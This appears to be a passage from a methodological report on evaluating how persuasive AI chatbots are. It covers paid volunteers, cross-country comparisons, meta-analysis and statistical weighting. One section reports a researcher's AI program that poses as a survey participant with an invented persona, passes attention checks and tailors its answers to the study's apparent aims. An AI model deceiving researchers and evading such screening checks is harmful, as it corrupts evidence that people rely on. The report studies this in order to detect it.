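When the average effect is small, even a large relative difference between groups is hard to detect. If two groups of equal size move by 1 point on average and one moves twice as far as the other, they move by about 0.7 and 1.3 points, a gap that few studies could detect. If an AI moves people by 12 points on average, the same ratio gives 8 and 16 points. A trait that researchers could safely ignore for a television advertisement might therefore matter a great deal in an AI test.

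Rankings of groups from older studies of news and campaigns may also not hold in studies that pay people to talk to an AI, because of the differences in reception discussed earlier. Neither the older studies nor the paid ones show who would choose to talk to a persuasive AI. Studies of leaflets and advertisements provide little evidence about typing, willingness to reveal personal details, or beliefs about machines. Canvassing studies cover conversation, but only with another person.

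Evaluators can test whether findings from older media apply to AI conversations by giving some participants a static message and others a conversation, then checking whether the same groups move furthest in both. For example, if slow readers respond as strongly as fast readers to the message but much less to the conversation, a recruitment plan based on studies of leaflets would have missed the importance of reading speed. With 2,000 participants divided equally between two groups and two formats, and an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the change in the gap between the groups from one format to the other would be about 2.6 points.

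## Do results from paid volunteers hold for other people?

In 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland, who had earlier run the army experiments on one-sided and two-sided talks, tried to explain why experiments and surveys on persuasion produced different results. In experiments, a talk or article often changed the opinions of a third to a half of its audience. Surveys, such as the Erie County voting study, found that campaigns changed few people's minds. Hovland argued that both results could be right because experiments and surveys studied different situations.

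### Captive audiences

Hovland's main explanation was that everyone in an experiment's exposed group receives the message, whether or not they would have chosen it. Outside the experiment, people choose what they read and watch, and they often choose sources they already agree with. A survey of a politician's usual audience after a speech will find little change, because most of them already agreed with the politician.

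He also noted that experimenters mostly recruited students, chose issues on which a short talk might plausibly change minds, and measured opinions soon afterwards. Surveys covered ordinary adults and deep-rooted opinions, such as which party to vote for, over a whole campaign. Nearly all of these differences make the effects in experiments look larger.

AI persuasion research has removed some of these differences. Its participants are adults of all ages, some studies cover presidential elections, and the longest follow-up came ten months after the typical conversation. But the audience is still captive, because researchers pay people to have the conversation.

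An evaluator could estimate the effect on the public by multiplying the effect measured in paid volunteers by the share of the public that would choose to have the conversation. This estimate could be wrong, because people who would choose the conversation may respond differently from those who wouldn't.

### Letting participants choose

Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski proposed a way to measure this in 2011. Researchers randomly assign participants to three groups instead of two. One group receives the message, one doesn't, and the third chooses. If c is the share of the third group that chooses the message, then:

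effect on choosers = (choice group's average − control group's average) / c

effect on everyone else = (exposed group's average − choice group's average) / (1 − c)

The first formula works because the choice group and the control group contain the same mix of people. The only difference is that the choosers in the choice group received the message, so any gap between the two groups' averages comes from those choosers. Dividing the gap by c gives the effect per chooser.

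Suppose the control group averages 40 on the attitude scale, the exposed group 50 and the choice group 42, and a quarter of the choice group picks the AI conversation. The standard experiment would report an effect of 10 points, but the average moves by only 2 points when people can choose. The effect on those who pick the conversation is 2 / 0.25 = 8 points, and the effect on everyone else, if they were exposed, would be (10 − 2) / 0.75, or about 10.7 points.

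This design becomes imprecise when few people choose the message. With three groups of 1,000 people, a standard deviation of 25 points and c at 10%, the standard error of the estimated effect on choosers is about 11 points, which is too large to be useful.

Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used a more precise design alongside the choice design in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), a book about partisan television news in America. They asked participants what they would prefer to watch, then assigned them programmes at random. If 300 of 3,000 participants would choose the message, this design gives 150 choosers in each of two conditions and a standard error of about 3 points. Its drawback is that it relies on what people say they would choose.

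Arceneaux and Johnson found that partisan news had weaker effects when participants could switch to entertainment. The people who preferred entertainment also reacted most strongly when they had to watch the news. The standard AI persuasion experiment includes many people who would never have started the conversation themselves. If AI conversations work the same way as partisan news, these people contribute more than their share of the average effect. But the reverse is also plausible, because people may avoid chatbots out of distrust, which would make them harder to persuade.

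None of the AI experiments described so far lets participants choose between a persuasive conversation and something they might rather do. Kalla's eight-week study comes closest, because participants decided what to discuss with their chatbot. An evaluator could offer a short video or a game as the alternative. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a chat about pensions would probably attract many people who would never open such a chat at home.

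### Persuading people and reaching them

Researchers can also measure the gap between a captive audience and the public by how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first compared chatbots with campaign videos in two experiments with more than 10,000 Americans from Prolific. The two were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

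The researchers then tried to recruit people outside a survey. They ran ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with the bot. One campaign offered no payment and another offered a dollar. The table shows their estimates of each method's "cost per persuaded voter", which is the cost of gaining one extra supporter of the policy.

| Method | Cost of each contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
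|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 per conversation | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta users | $2.64 per conversation | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific members | $2.39 per conversation | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | 5 cents per view | 0.05 pp | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1%, for advertisements but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

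If an advertisement kept 14% of its survey effect, the experts' median estimate, it would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertisements would be cheaper than the chatbot if they kept more than about 2% of their survey effect. If the chatbot also kept 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

So the comparison of $48–$74 with $100 doesn't reliably show which method is cheaper. But because the assumptions favoured the chatbots, they make the researchers' overall conclusion, that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than ordinary campaigning, more convincing.

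That conclusion depends mostly on reach. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had only around 110,000 active users in the US, so persuading 5% of them would produce about 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people.

The researchers also compared the transcripts from the two sources and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta. This is some of the most direct evidence that paid volunteers differ from other people in a way that matters for persuasion. The few Meta users who took part had chosen to answer an advertisement, so people who ignored it might be even less responsive. But the comparison involved few Meta conversations, and the researchers did not measure how much the Meta users' opinions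 changed.

The research setting may also matter. Hedrih (2026) suggests in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants may have thought the AI was neutral because they met it in a scientific study. In the first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a person, but both versions appeared inside a university survey. Someone who meets the same chatbot on a political party's website has more reason to be suspicious.

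The finding that chatbots and advertisements are equally persuasive does not hold for newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models in August 2025. On in-state fees, the models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. A better model lowers the cost of persuading people who talk to it, but has no effect on the 99% who scroll past the invitation.

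### The case for generalising

Among people who receive a message, volunteers often respond much like everyone else. Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix (2018) examined 27 pairs of survey experiments, with 101,745 responses in total. Each pair consisted of an experiment on a nationally representative American sample and a repeat of it on an online convenience sample.

Earlier research had shown that the average effects in such pairs tend to agree. This might be because the effect is much the same for everyone, in which case almost any sample would do. Or the effect might vary a lot between people, but in ways unrelated to who joins an online panel. In that case, the agreement could disappear with a different panel or target population.

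The researchers compared effects within subgroups, such as younger and older people or Democrats and Republicans, to find out which explanation was right. The effects were similar across subgroups, with some exceptions, which supports the more reassuring explanation.

This is strong evidence for the kinds of experiment they studied, most of which used short texts, but weaker evidence for AI conversations. Short texts tend to have small effects, which hide differences between groups, as with the television advertisements in the previous section. The "nationally representative" samples also consisted of people willing to take surveys, so the comparison can't show how people who refuse all surveys would respond. Everyone in both kinds of sample received the message, so Hovland's point about captive audiences applies equally to both.

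The most reassuring evidence from AI studies is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups (see the first section). Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, to form these subgroups.

The 49 subgroups overlap, since each participant appears once in every division, so they don't count as 49 separate tests. A subgroup can also miss significance just because it is small, so the four without a significant result aren't evidence that humans persuade some people better than the AI does. It would be very surprising if the AI's lead existed only in some narrow type of volunteer.

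But the size of the lead was much less consistent, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Some of this spread must be due to chance, since 49 estimates of the same quantity would vary anyway. The rest could matter a great deal to an evaluator estimating the lead in a population with a different mix of people.

### Why a stable ranking doesn't fix the size

Suppose an AI moves volunteers by 12 points and a human persuader moves them by 6. The same persuaders might move people who would never volunteer by only 4 points and 2. The AI is twice as persuasive as the human in both groups, but its result with volunteers is three times its effect on non-volunteers.

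If every persuader's effect on the public is k times its effect on volunteers, the persuaders rank in the same order in both groups for any k above zero. Testing more persuaders on the same volunteers therefore provides no information about k.

In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss one of two issues with one of four models. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of participants who agreed with the model's position.

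| Model | In-state college fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average | 20.3 | 13.6 |

The models' ranking is almost the same for both issues. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 swap places, but the gaps between them are small enough to be chance. The average effect is a third smaller for the minimum wage. Both groups of participants came at random from the same pool, so the drop is due to the issue rather than the participants. Changing the participants could similarly shrink every effect without changing the ranking.

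The study also hints that effect sizes can differ even between two samples from the same panel. A technical fault made the minimum wage advertisement appear as a blank page, so the researchers borrowed an estimate of 9.7 points from their 2025 experiment, which had also recruited through Prolific. When they adjusted it for differences between the two samples in ten traits, it fell to 5.9 points.

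They describe those differences as small, so the drop is surprisingly large. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although adjustments of this kind usually increase it. Relying on the exact size of the drop would be unwise without a second experiment.

The models' persuasiveness rankings can change too. GPT-4.1 ranked second of the four models when they were simply told to persuade. When they were told to rely on information, its effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points and it ranked last. Different participants could change the rankings in a similar way if they differed in a trait that affects one model's persuasiveness more than another's.

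Paid volunteers may read more of a long message than other people would, which matters because the AI's lead over the debaters depended on its long, fast replies. Paid participants have a reason to read the AI's 294 words at a time, but members of the public who skim long messages might respond better to a human who writes 54 words at a time.

### Three countries

Google DeepMind's evaluation provides the broadest comparison of countries, with 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. For each of the three subjects, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether four outcomes differed between countries: two kinds of belief change and two kinds of action, such as signing a petition and giving up money.

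India differed significantly from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US did not differ significantly from each other in 9 of 14. The researchers sensibly conclude that results from one region may not hold in another, but the tests don't show that Indians are easier or harder for an AI to persuade.

The main problem is that the tests compared raw rates of mind-changing, which include people who only read the cards. Suppose 50% of Indians change their minds after reading the cards and 60% after talking to the AI, while the British figures are 30% and 40%. The AI adds 10 points in both countries, but the test would show a large difference between them.

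Several features of the experiment also differed between countries:

- **Topics.** Participants discussed policies of national interest, with three for each country. An Indian result might reflect an easier topic, just as the minimum wage and college fees produced different effects in the American study.
- **Money.** In the policy experiments, participants could give up part of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180. In the investment experiments, the bonus was £1 or $1, but still ₹180 in India. Indian participants therefore had the same sum at stake in both, while British and American participants had a third as much in the second.
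- **Recruitment.** All participants came from crowd-working platforms. People who do paid tasks online are probably less typical of India than of the UK or US, because a smaller share of Indian adults use the internet.

The adaptations made sense, since people in Delhi would give meaningless answers to questions about a British policy. But with these adaptations, the gap has at least three possible explanations besides susceptibility to AI.

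Akbulut and colleagues could get closer to an answer by comparing how much the AI adds beyond the cards in each country. The sample may be too small for a precise result, since each country had roughly 300 to 400 people per condition in each subject. For a yes-or-no outcome that about half of participants show, the difference between the Indian and British gains would have a margin of error of around 10 percentage points.

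A future study could use one topic that matters in every country, such as whether to ban phones in schools, and pay a bonus worth the same number of hours of work at local wages. Even then, a difference between India and the UK might not hold for other topics. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, Americans changed their views less than Canadians and Poles did, probably because Americans had firmer opinions about their candidates.

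### Spread between studies

Results vary widely even when researchers recruit from similar panels. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither was clearly more persuasive.

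The results vary widely around the average. The researchers estimated that 76% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the studies and not from chance (I² = 76%). The AI was probably more persuasive than the humans in some of these studies and less persuasive in others.

The differing results may not be due to the participants, because the studies also differed in almost every other way. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the topics from vaccines to quiz questions. Some participants had a conversation, while others read a single message. The "human persuader" could be a campaign video or an opponent in a debate.

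When Hölbling and colleagues included the model, format and topic in one analysis, these explained 82% of the variation between studies. They warn that this may be an illusion, because the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results. A formula based on so few results can fit them well but predict the next study badly.

The meta-analysis can't show whether paid volunteers differ from other people, because every study in it used paid volunteers. By the paper's counts, 69% of the participants came from Prolific, and the rest came from two similar services, Lucid and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both Mechanical Turk results came from a single paper about vaccine messages written by GPT-3, so differences between the three services would mostly reflect differences in models and topics. The search for studies ended in May 2025, too early to include studies of the newer models that beat campaign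 advertisements and expert debaters.

*DeliberationBench* indirectly compares volunteers with a more representative group. Hewitt and colleagues took their 65 policy proposals from four deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers select citizens at random, give them balanced information, and record their opinions before and after they discuss the issues in small groups. Each poll had between 393 and 962 American participants. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the changes in opinion in these polls with those after the AI conversations described earlier, whose 4,088 participants came from Prolific.

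Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This pattern held across political parties and initial attitudes, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one kind of volunteer.

But this is a correlation across proposals, so, like a ranking, it doesn't show whether the groups moved by similar amounts. It would be perfect even if every proposal moved one group exactly twice as far as another. The subgroup results therefore show only that different groups tended to move more on the same proposals.

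The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the deliberative polls, but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Randomly selected citizens may be more willing to compromise than Prolific members, or people may compromise more when they meet their opponents. To separate these explanations, researchers could invite some of the citizens selected for the next deliberative poll to talk to an AI instead.

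### AI programs that take surveys

All of this evidence assumes that the volunteers are people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (November 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood tested that assumption by building an AI program that completes online surveys by itself. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, kept its answers consistent with an invented life story, and adjusted its writing to that persona's education level.

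Westwood's program could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reported such findings alongside new evidence that chatbots can sway voters. That evidence comes from online panels, so programs like Westwood's could distort it.

Random assignment spreads the programs evenly between the exposed and control groups, but it doesn't remove them from the result. If a share b of participants are programs, e is the effect on real people and m is the effect on the programs, the measured effect is:

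(1 − b) × e + b × m

Suppose the true effect on people is 10 points and a fifth of the participants are programs. The measured effect would be 8 points if the programs gave the same rating whatever they read, and 13 points if they tailored their ratings to the study's apparent purpose and reported a 25-point change.

Language models that take part in surveys could also bias comparisons between persuaders, which are otherwise the safest results from volunteers. A model might change its answers more after reading another AI model's arguments than a human's, or might just respond more to long, factual messages. Either would increase the AI's apparent lead, and the error would be the same in every subgroup if the models invented their ages and party loyalties at random.

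The usual defences offer little protection against automated participants. A screener that asks for a few coherent sentences and has GPT-4 mark them is easier for a language model to pass than for many people. Disabling copying and pasting, as the UK researchers did in 2026, wouldn't stop a program that can type.

Westwood showed what such a program can do but didn't measure how many are already in use. A related problem is common. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) found that 34% of the Prolific members they surveyed had used AI to help answer written questions. Someone who does this still reads at least part of the survey and may change their mind, but a written answer is no longer good evidence that they were paying attention.

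Two results from the 2026 UK project are hard to explain if they came only from automated participants. Part of the AI's effect on attitudes was still detectable months later, but a program with no record of the earlier conversation should not show a lasting change. Participants also gave more of their £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI, whereas someone running programs for profit would presumably set them to keep the money.

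These checks are only partial, but an evaluator could test for the problem directly by inviting a random group of panel members to take part in a supervised room or on a video call, while the rest take part online as usual. With 400 supervised participants, 2,000 online and an unexplained standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' persuasion effects would be about 3 points. People may behave differently under supervision, and some of those invited will decline, so a difference wouldn't prove that programs had caused it.

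Some probability panels recruit by sending letters to randomly chosen addresses, which also makes them harder for AI programs to enter. A program can't volunteer for a panel that accepts only invited households, although a household member could still let an AI answer for them. Such panels cost more per participant, but they also reach some people who would never have signed up for Prolific.

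## How should the results of different groups be weighted?

Few evaluators can afford a sample that matches the public in every way. They can correct part of the mismatch afterwards by weighting, which means counting some participants more than others in the average. Deciding whom the average should describe is harder than calculating it, because the same conversations can produce different averages for the public, the model's users and the people the model affects most.

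### What a weight does

Suppose 40% of a country's adults are graduates, but graduates make up 70% of the 1,000 people in an experiment. Suppose also that the AI moves graduates by 8 points and everyone else by 12. The unweighted average effect is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 9.2 points. Weighting each group by its share of the country's adults gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.4 points.

To get the second figure from the sample, researchers give every participant a weight:

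weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

| Group | Population share | Sample share | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 70% | 0.57 | 8 pp |
| Others | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 12 pp |

The 700 graduates now count as 400 people and the 300 others as 600.

The researchers then calculate the weighted average rating of the exposed group and subtract the control group's. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) recommends this method as simple and reliable. Researchers have to divide each group's weighted sum by that group's own total weight, because chance may put a few more graduates in one group than in the other.

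The error from leaving out the weights is the sum over all groups of:

(sample share − population share) × group's effect

In the example, this is 0.3 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = −1.2 points, which is the gap between 9.2 and 10.4.

The differences in share always add up to zero, so the terms cancel if the AI moves everyone equally. Each term is also zero if the shares match. Weighting by a trait therefore matters only if the sample has the wrong mix of that trait and the AI's effect varies with it. Prior attitude is a good candidate for weighting, since opponents moved much further than average in the UK experiments.

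### The cost in precision

A weighted average relies heavily on a few people, so chance affects it more. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses this as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (700 × 0.57² + 300 × 2²), or about 700, so the weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted result from 700 people. (It's a coincidence that the sample also contains 700 graduates.) With a standard deviation of 25 points, weighting raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.9 points.

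*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) gives a version that needs only each group's share of the population and of the sample. Researchers square each group's population share, divide the result by the group's sample share, and add these values across groups. They then divide the number of participants by that sum. In the example, this gives 1,000 / (0.4²/0.7 + 0.6²/0.3) = 700.

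Having too few people from a group reduces precision much more than having too many. If graduates are 40% of the population but only 10% of a sample of 1,000, the effective sample size is 500, because 100 graduates have to represent 400. A sample with 70% graduates is just as far from the true share, but its effective size is 700. If 95% of the sample were graduates, leaving only 50 non-graduates, the effective size would drop to 136. Recruiting equal numbers of each would give 962, so an evaluator can do this to compare the two groups and lose very little precision in the national average.

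*balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for weighting, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. If non-graduates' ratings were much more spread out than graduates', the true loss of precision would be larger than the formula gives. The effective sample size is therefore a useful approximation, but the confidence interval should be calculated from the data.

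Large weights can make estimates less precise, which can change a study's conclusions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment on how people want AI to be regulated, had few participants with little education in India and South Africa, so it gave them large weights. Several preferences, including one for safety among participants in China and India, were statistically significant without weights but fell just short with them. The weighted and unweighted estimates were in the same direction.

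Researchers sometimes trim extreme weights to limit this loss of precision. In the example, capping the weight for non-graduates at 1.5 would raise the effective sample size to about 800, but the estimate would be 10.1 points, an error of 0.3 points. *weightflow* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how to choose the cap that minimises an estimate of the squared bias plus the variance. This is better than choosing a cap after seeing which one gives the most attractive result.

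### When is weighting worth it?

Evaluators can use the same sum of squared bias and variance to decide whether to use weights at all. Without weights, the example has a bias of 1.2 points and a standard error of 1.58, which gives a typical error of √(1.2² + 1.58²), or 2.0 points. Weighting removes the bias but raises the standard error to 1.89, so the typical error is also 1.89 points, only slightly lower than without weights.

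With 1,000 participants, the unweighted average would usually be closer to the truth if the effects on graduates and non-graduates differed by less than about 3.5 points. With 10,000 participants, that threshold would fall to about 1.1 points. Large experiments therefore have more to gain from weighting, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias that weighting corrects.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Miratrix and colleagues reanalysed experiments from seven surveys by YouGov, a polling company that supplies weights with its data. Counting Democrats and Republicans separately, they had 92 experiments, each with 145 to 504 participants.

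Weighting raised the standard errors by an average of 32%, which would take about 75% more participants to offset. The number of statistically significant effects fell from 65 to 52. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the weighted and unweighted effects differed by more than chance would produce.

One recommended approach is to start with the unweighted result to find out whether the message had any effect on the people in the study. Researchers who also need to know how large the effect is in the population should then calculate the weighted result and compare the two. A clear difference suggests that some groups respond more than others.

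This advice is only partly reassuring for AI persuasion experiments. YouGov already selects its samples to resemble the public, and Miratrix and colleagues call population estimates from convenience samples "rather tenuous". Analysing the parties separately also removed one of the main reasons effects vary. Experiments with a few hundred people could easily miss a difference of two or three points, which would matter when a model moves people by ten points.

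### Several traits at once

Samples usually differ from the population in more than one way. Suppose half the country's adults are aged 50 or over, but only 300 of the 1,000 participants are. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on education, then on age, and repeats these steps until the weighted sample matches on both.

| Group | Participants | After matching education | After matching age | After repeating | Final weight |
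|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 50 | 520 | 297 | 226 | 239 | 0.46 |
| Graduates 50 and over | 180 | 103 | 150 | 161 | 0.89 |
| Others under 50 | 180 | 360 | 274 | 261 | 1.45 |
| Others 50 and over | 120 | 240 | 350 | 339 | 2.82 |

The first step multiplies all graduates by 0.57 and everyone else by 2. This corrects the education totals, but people under 50 now count as 657 instead of 500. The second step scales each age group to 500, which leaves graduates slightly short, at 376. After a few more rounds, both education and age match their targets. Correcting for age as well reduces the effective sample size by another 70 people, to about 630.

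Raking needs only the population total for each trait, but it preserves the sample's relationship between traits. If young graduates are particularly keen to join panels, raking won't fully correct their overrepresentation, even though the weighted totals for age and education match the population.

Post-stratification avoids this problem by matching every combination of traits, such as graduates under 50. But researchers need to know how many people in the population have each combination, and the sample is soon too small to cover them all. Two sexes, six age groups, five levels of education and twelve regions make 720 combinations. With 1,000 participants, many combinations would be empty and others would contain one person with a very large weight.

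Both methods estimate the weights from the sample, which adds uncertainty. Ferreira warns that treating the final weights as fixed makes standard errors too small. His software draws many new samples at random from the original participants, repeats every weighting step on each one, and measures how much the resulting estimate varies.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

When there are too many combinations to weight directly, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate the effect in each one. This is multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP:

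1. Divide the population into small cells, such as female graduates aged 30 to 44 in Wales, and look up the number of people in each.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the persuasive effect from the traits that define the cells. The model pulls the estimates for small cells towards those for similar people.
3. Multiply each cell's estimated effect by its share of the population, and add up the results.

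The second step makes the method different from ordinary weighting. In the simplest version, the model pulls every cell towards the overall average:

estimate = average + B × (cell's own result − average)

B is V / (V + SE²), where V is the variance of the true effects between cells and SE is the standard error of the cell's own result.

Suppose the average effect is 10 points, the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and a cell with 20 participants shows an effect of 20 points. With ten people in each condition, the standard error is about 11 points, so B is 0.11 and the estimate is 11.1, close to the average. If the cell had 2,000 participants and showed the same effect, B would be 0.93 and the estimate would be 19.3, close to the cell's own result.

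Psychologists rarely use multilevel regression and poststratification for experiments, because they assume that random assignment is enough. In *Know your population and know your model*, Kennedy and Gelman (2019) object that if an effect varies between groups, its average can't be interpreted without naming a population. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) applies the method to this problem.

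Pulling estimates towards the average also means that if a small group is much easier to persuade than others, the model will underestimate how persuadable it is. For persuasion evaluations, MRP is therefore better suited to estimating a national average than to finding vulnerable people, unless the evaluator has recruited enough of them for the estimate to rely mainly on their own results.

### What weights can't repair

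A group with no participants can't be weighted, because its weight would require dividing by its sample share, which is zero. Suppose a tenth of the population reads too poorly to take part, so the 10.4-point effect describes only the rest. If the effect on the missing people could be between 0 and 25 points, the national average could be between 9.4 and 11.9. MRP would guess the missing group's effect from other people's results, and the guess might be good, but the experiment can't confirm it.

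Such gaps are common in detailed comparisons. Hadfield and Konya examined Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with about 1,000 participants in each round. Their population data divide the world into 2,699 groups by country, sex and age, so most groups have no participants in any given round. They calculate the effective sample size only over the groups with participants, so a large value doesn't show that every group is included.

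Unmeasured traits are a worse problem because researchers can't see when the sample and the population differ on them. Suppose every participant is happy to chat with an AI, but only half the population is, among both graduates and non-graduates. If the AI would shift the reluctant half's views half as far, the true average is 0.5 × 10.4 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 7.8 points. The weighted estimate of 10.4 is then 2.6 points too high, while the unweighted 9.2 is only 1.4 points too high. Weighting by education makes the estimate worse here because the education imbalance had partly offset the error from missing reluctant people.

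Recruiting more participants from the same pool wouldn't help much. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a stricter effective sample size that counts bias as well as chance: the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. In the example, this gives about 240 people instead of 700. Even with a million participants, it would stay below 370.

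An evaluator can calculate Kish's figure from the weights alone, but the stricter figure requires knowing the true answer or assuming a plausible bias. The vaccine researchers could compare surveys with official vaccination records. Persuasion evaluators have no such record of how much a conversation would change the views of people who refuse to take part.

### Whose average?

So far, the aim has been to describe the average adult, but other aims are reasonable. Hadfield and Konya count each person equally by default, but note that a survey on adapting to climate change might instead give more weight to countries that are more vulnerable to it. Persuasion evaluators also have to decide whether to count everyone equally or give some groups more weight.

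| Rule | Graduates' share of the average | Effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 70% | 9.2 pp | 1,000 |
| Population | 40% | 10.4 pp | 700 |
| Exposure, if graduates are twice as likely to meet the system | 57% | 9.7 pp | 927 |
| Harm, if each point does twice as much damage to others | 25% | 11.0 pp | 509 |
| Most affected group only | 0% | 12.0 pp | 300 |

**Population weights** suit questions about the whole public, such as how a referendum result might change if everyone talked to the model. Census figures are public, so other people can check the weights. Not everyone will talk to the model, but nobody knows before a release who will, and the population is at least a fixed reference point for comparing models tested in different years.

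**Exposure weights** reflect each group's share of the people who will use the system. If graduates are twice as likely as non-graduates to use it, they count for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 against 0.6 for non-graduates, so they get 57% of the total weight. With these weights, the average change per user is 9.7 points.

The change in the whole public's average opinion also depends on how many people use the system. If 14% do, the average moves by 0.14 × 9.7, or about 1.4 points.

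Exposure can change quickly, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of the data on it. An evaluator can partly address these problems by trying several values for exposure. If graduates were five times as likely to encounter the system, the figure would be 8.9 points instead of 9.7.

Deliberate campaigns are harder to account for because the campaigner chooses the audience. Someone who knows that non-graduates are easier to persuade will contact them first, and the average effect among the people reached will approach 12 points. Exposure weights based on ordinary use would understate the danger of such a campaign.

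**Harm weights** multiply each group's share of the population by how much damage a point of persuasion does to it. Bad investment advice might hurt people without savings more than people who can absorb a loss. If each point does twice as much damage to non-graduates as to graduates, non-graduates get a weight of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and graduates get 0.4, which gives 11.0 points.

Critics can reasonably ask where the number two came from, since an evaluator who wants a model to look safe could choose a smaller one. But population weights also involve a judgement, because using them to measure harm treats a point of persuasion as equally harmful to everybody. The best defence is to show how much the result changes with the number. Here, raising it from two to five only moves the result from 11.0 to 11.5 points, because any weighted average must lie between 8 and 12.

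A second objection, which I find more persuasive, is that an average of 11.0 "harm-weighted points" is hard to understand. It no longer shows how far anybody moved, and calculating it requires assuming that 20 points of movement do exactly twice the harm of 10. Reporting each group's effect beside a separate judgement of the harm would be clearer than combining them.

**Worst-group weights** count only the group that the model persuades most. The argument for them is that a model shouldn't pass a safety test just because most people resist it. Under EU law, some sales practices are already judged by their effect on a vulnerable group for a similar reason. But the people who are persuaded most are not always harmed most, and the model might persuade them of something that is good for them. An evaluator should therefore use this rule only when the model is persuading people towards something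 harmful.

The choice of weights can change which of two models looks more persuasive. Suppose a second model moves graduates by 11 points and others by 9.5. With population weights, it scores 10.1, below the first model's 10.4. With exposure weights, it scores 10.4, above the first model's 9.7. A company that set its weights after seeing these results could choose which model looked more persuasive.

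### Finding the worst group by accident

Worst-group results are also very sensitive to chance. Suppose an AI moves everyone by exactly 10 points, and an evaluator divides 1,000 participants into 20 groups of 50. With 25 people in each condition and a standard deviation of 25 points, each group's result has a standard error of about 7 points. The highest of the 20 results will be about 23 points on average, so the evaluator would report a highly vulnerable group even though the AI affects every group equally.

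Smaller groups increase this upward bias, so an evaluator can produce a more alarming figure by dividing people more finely. The simplest protection is to name the groups in advance and recruit enough people for each. An evaluator who wants to search for unexpected groups can use half the participants to find the most affected group and the other half to measure the effect on it. The second half's results weren't used to choose the group, so the choice doesn't bias the estimate upward.

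*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) also proposes a solution, which is to set a minimum group size, such as 30% of the people studied, and estimate the worst average effect in any group at least that large. In the example population, a minimum of 60% gives 12 points, because non-graduates make up exactly that share. A minimum of 80% gives 11.0 points, because the group has to include some graduates, and a minimum of 100% gives the population average of 10.4. To use this method, an evaluator has to state how small a group can be before its result no longer counts.

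Testing many groups for significance causes similar false alarms. If there is no real effect in any of 49 independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92%.

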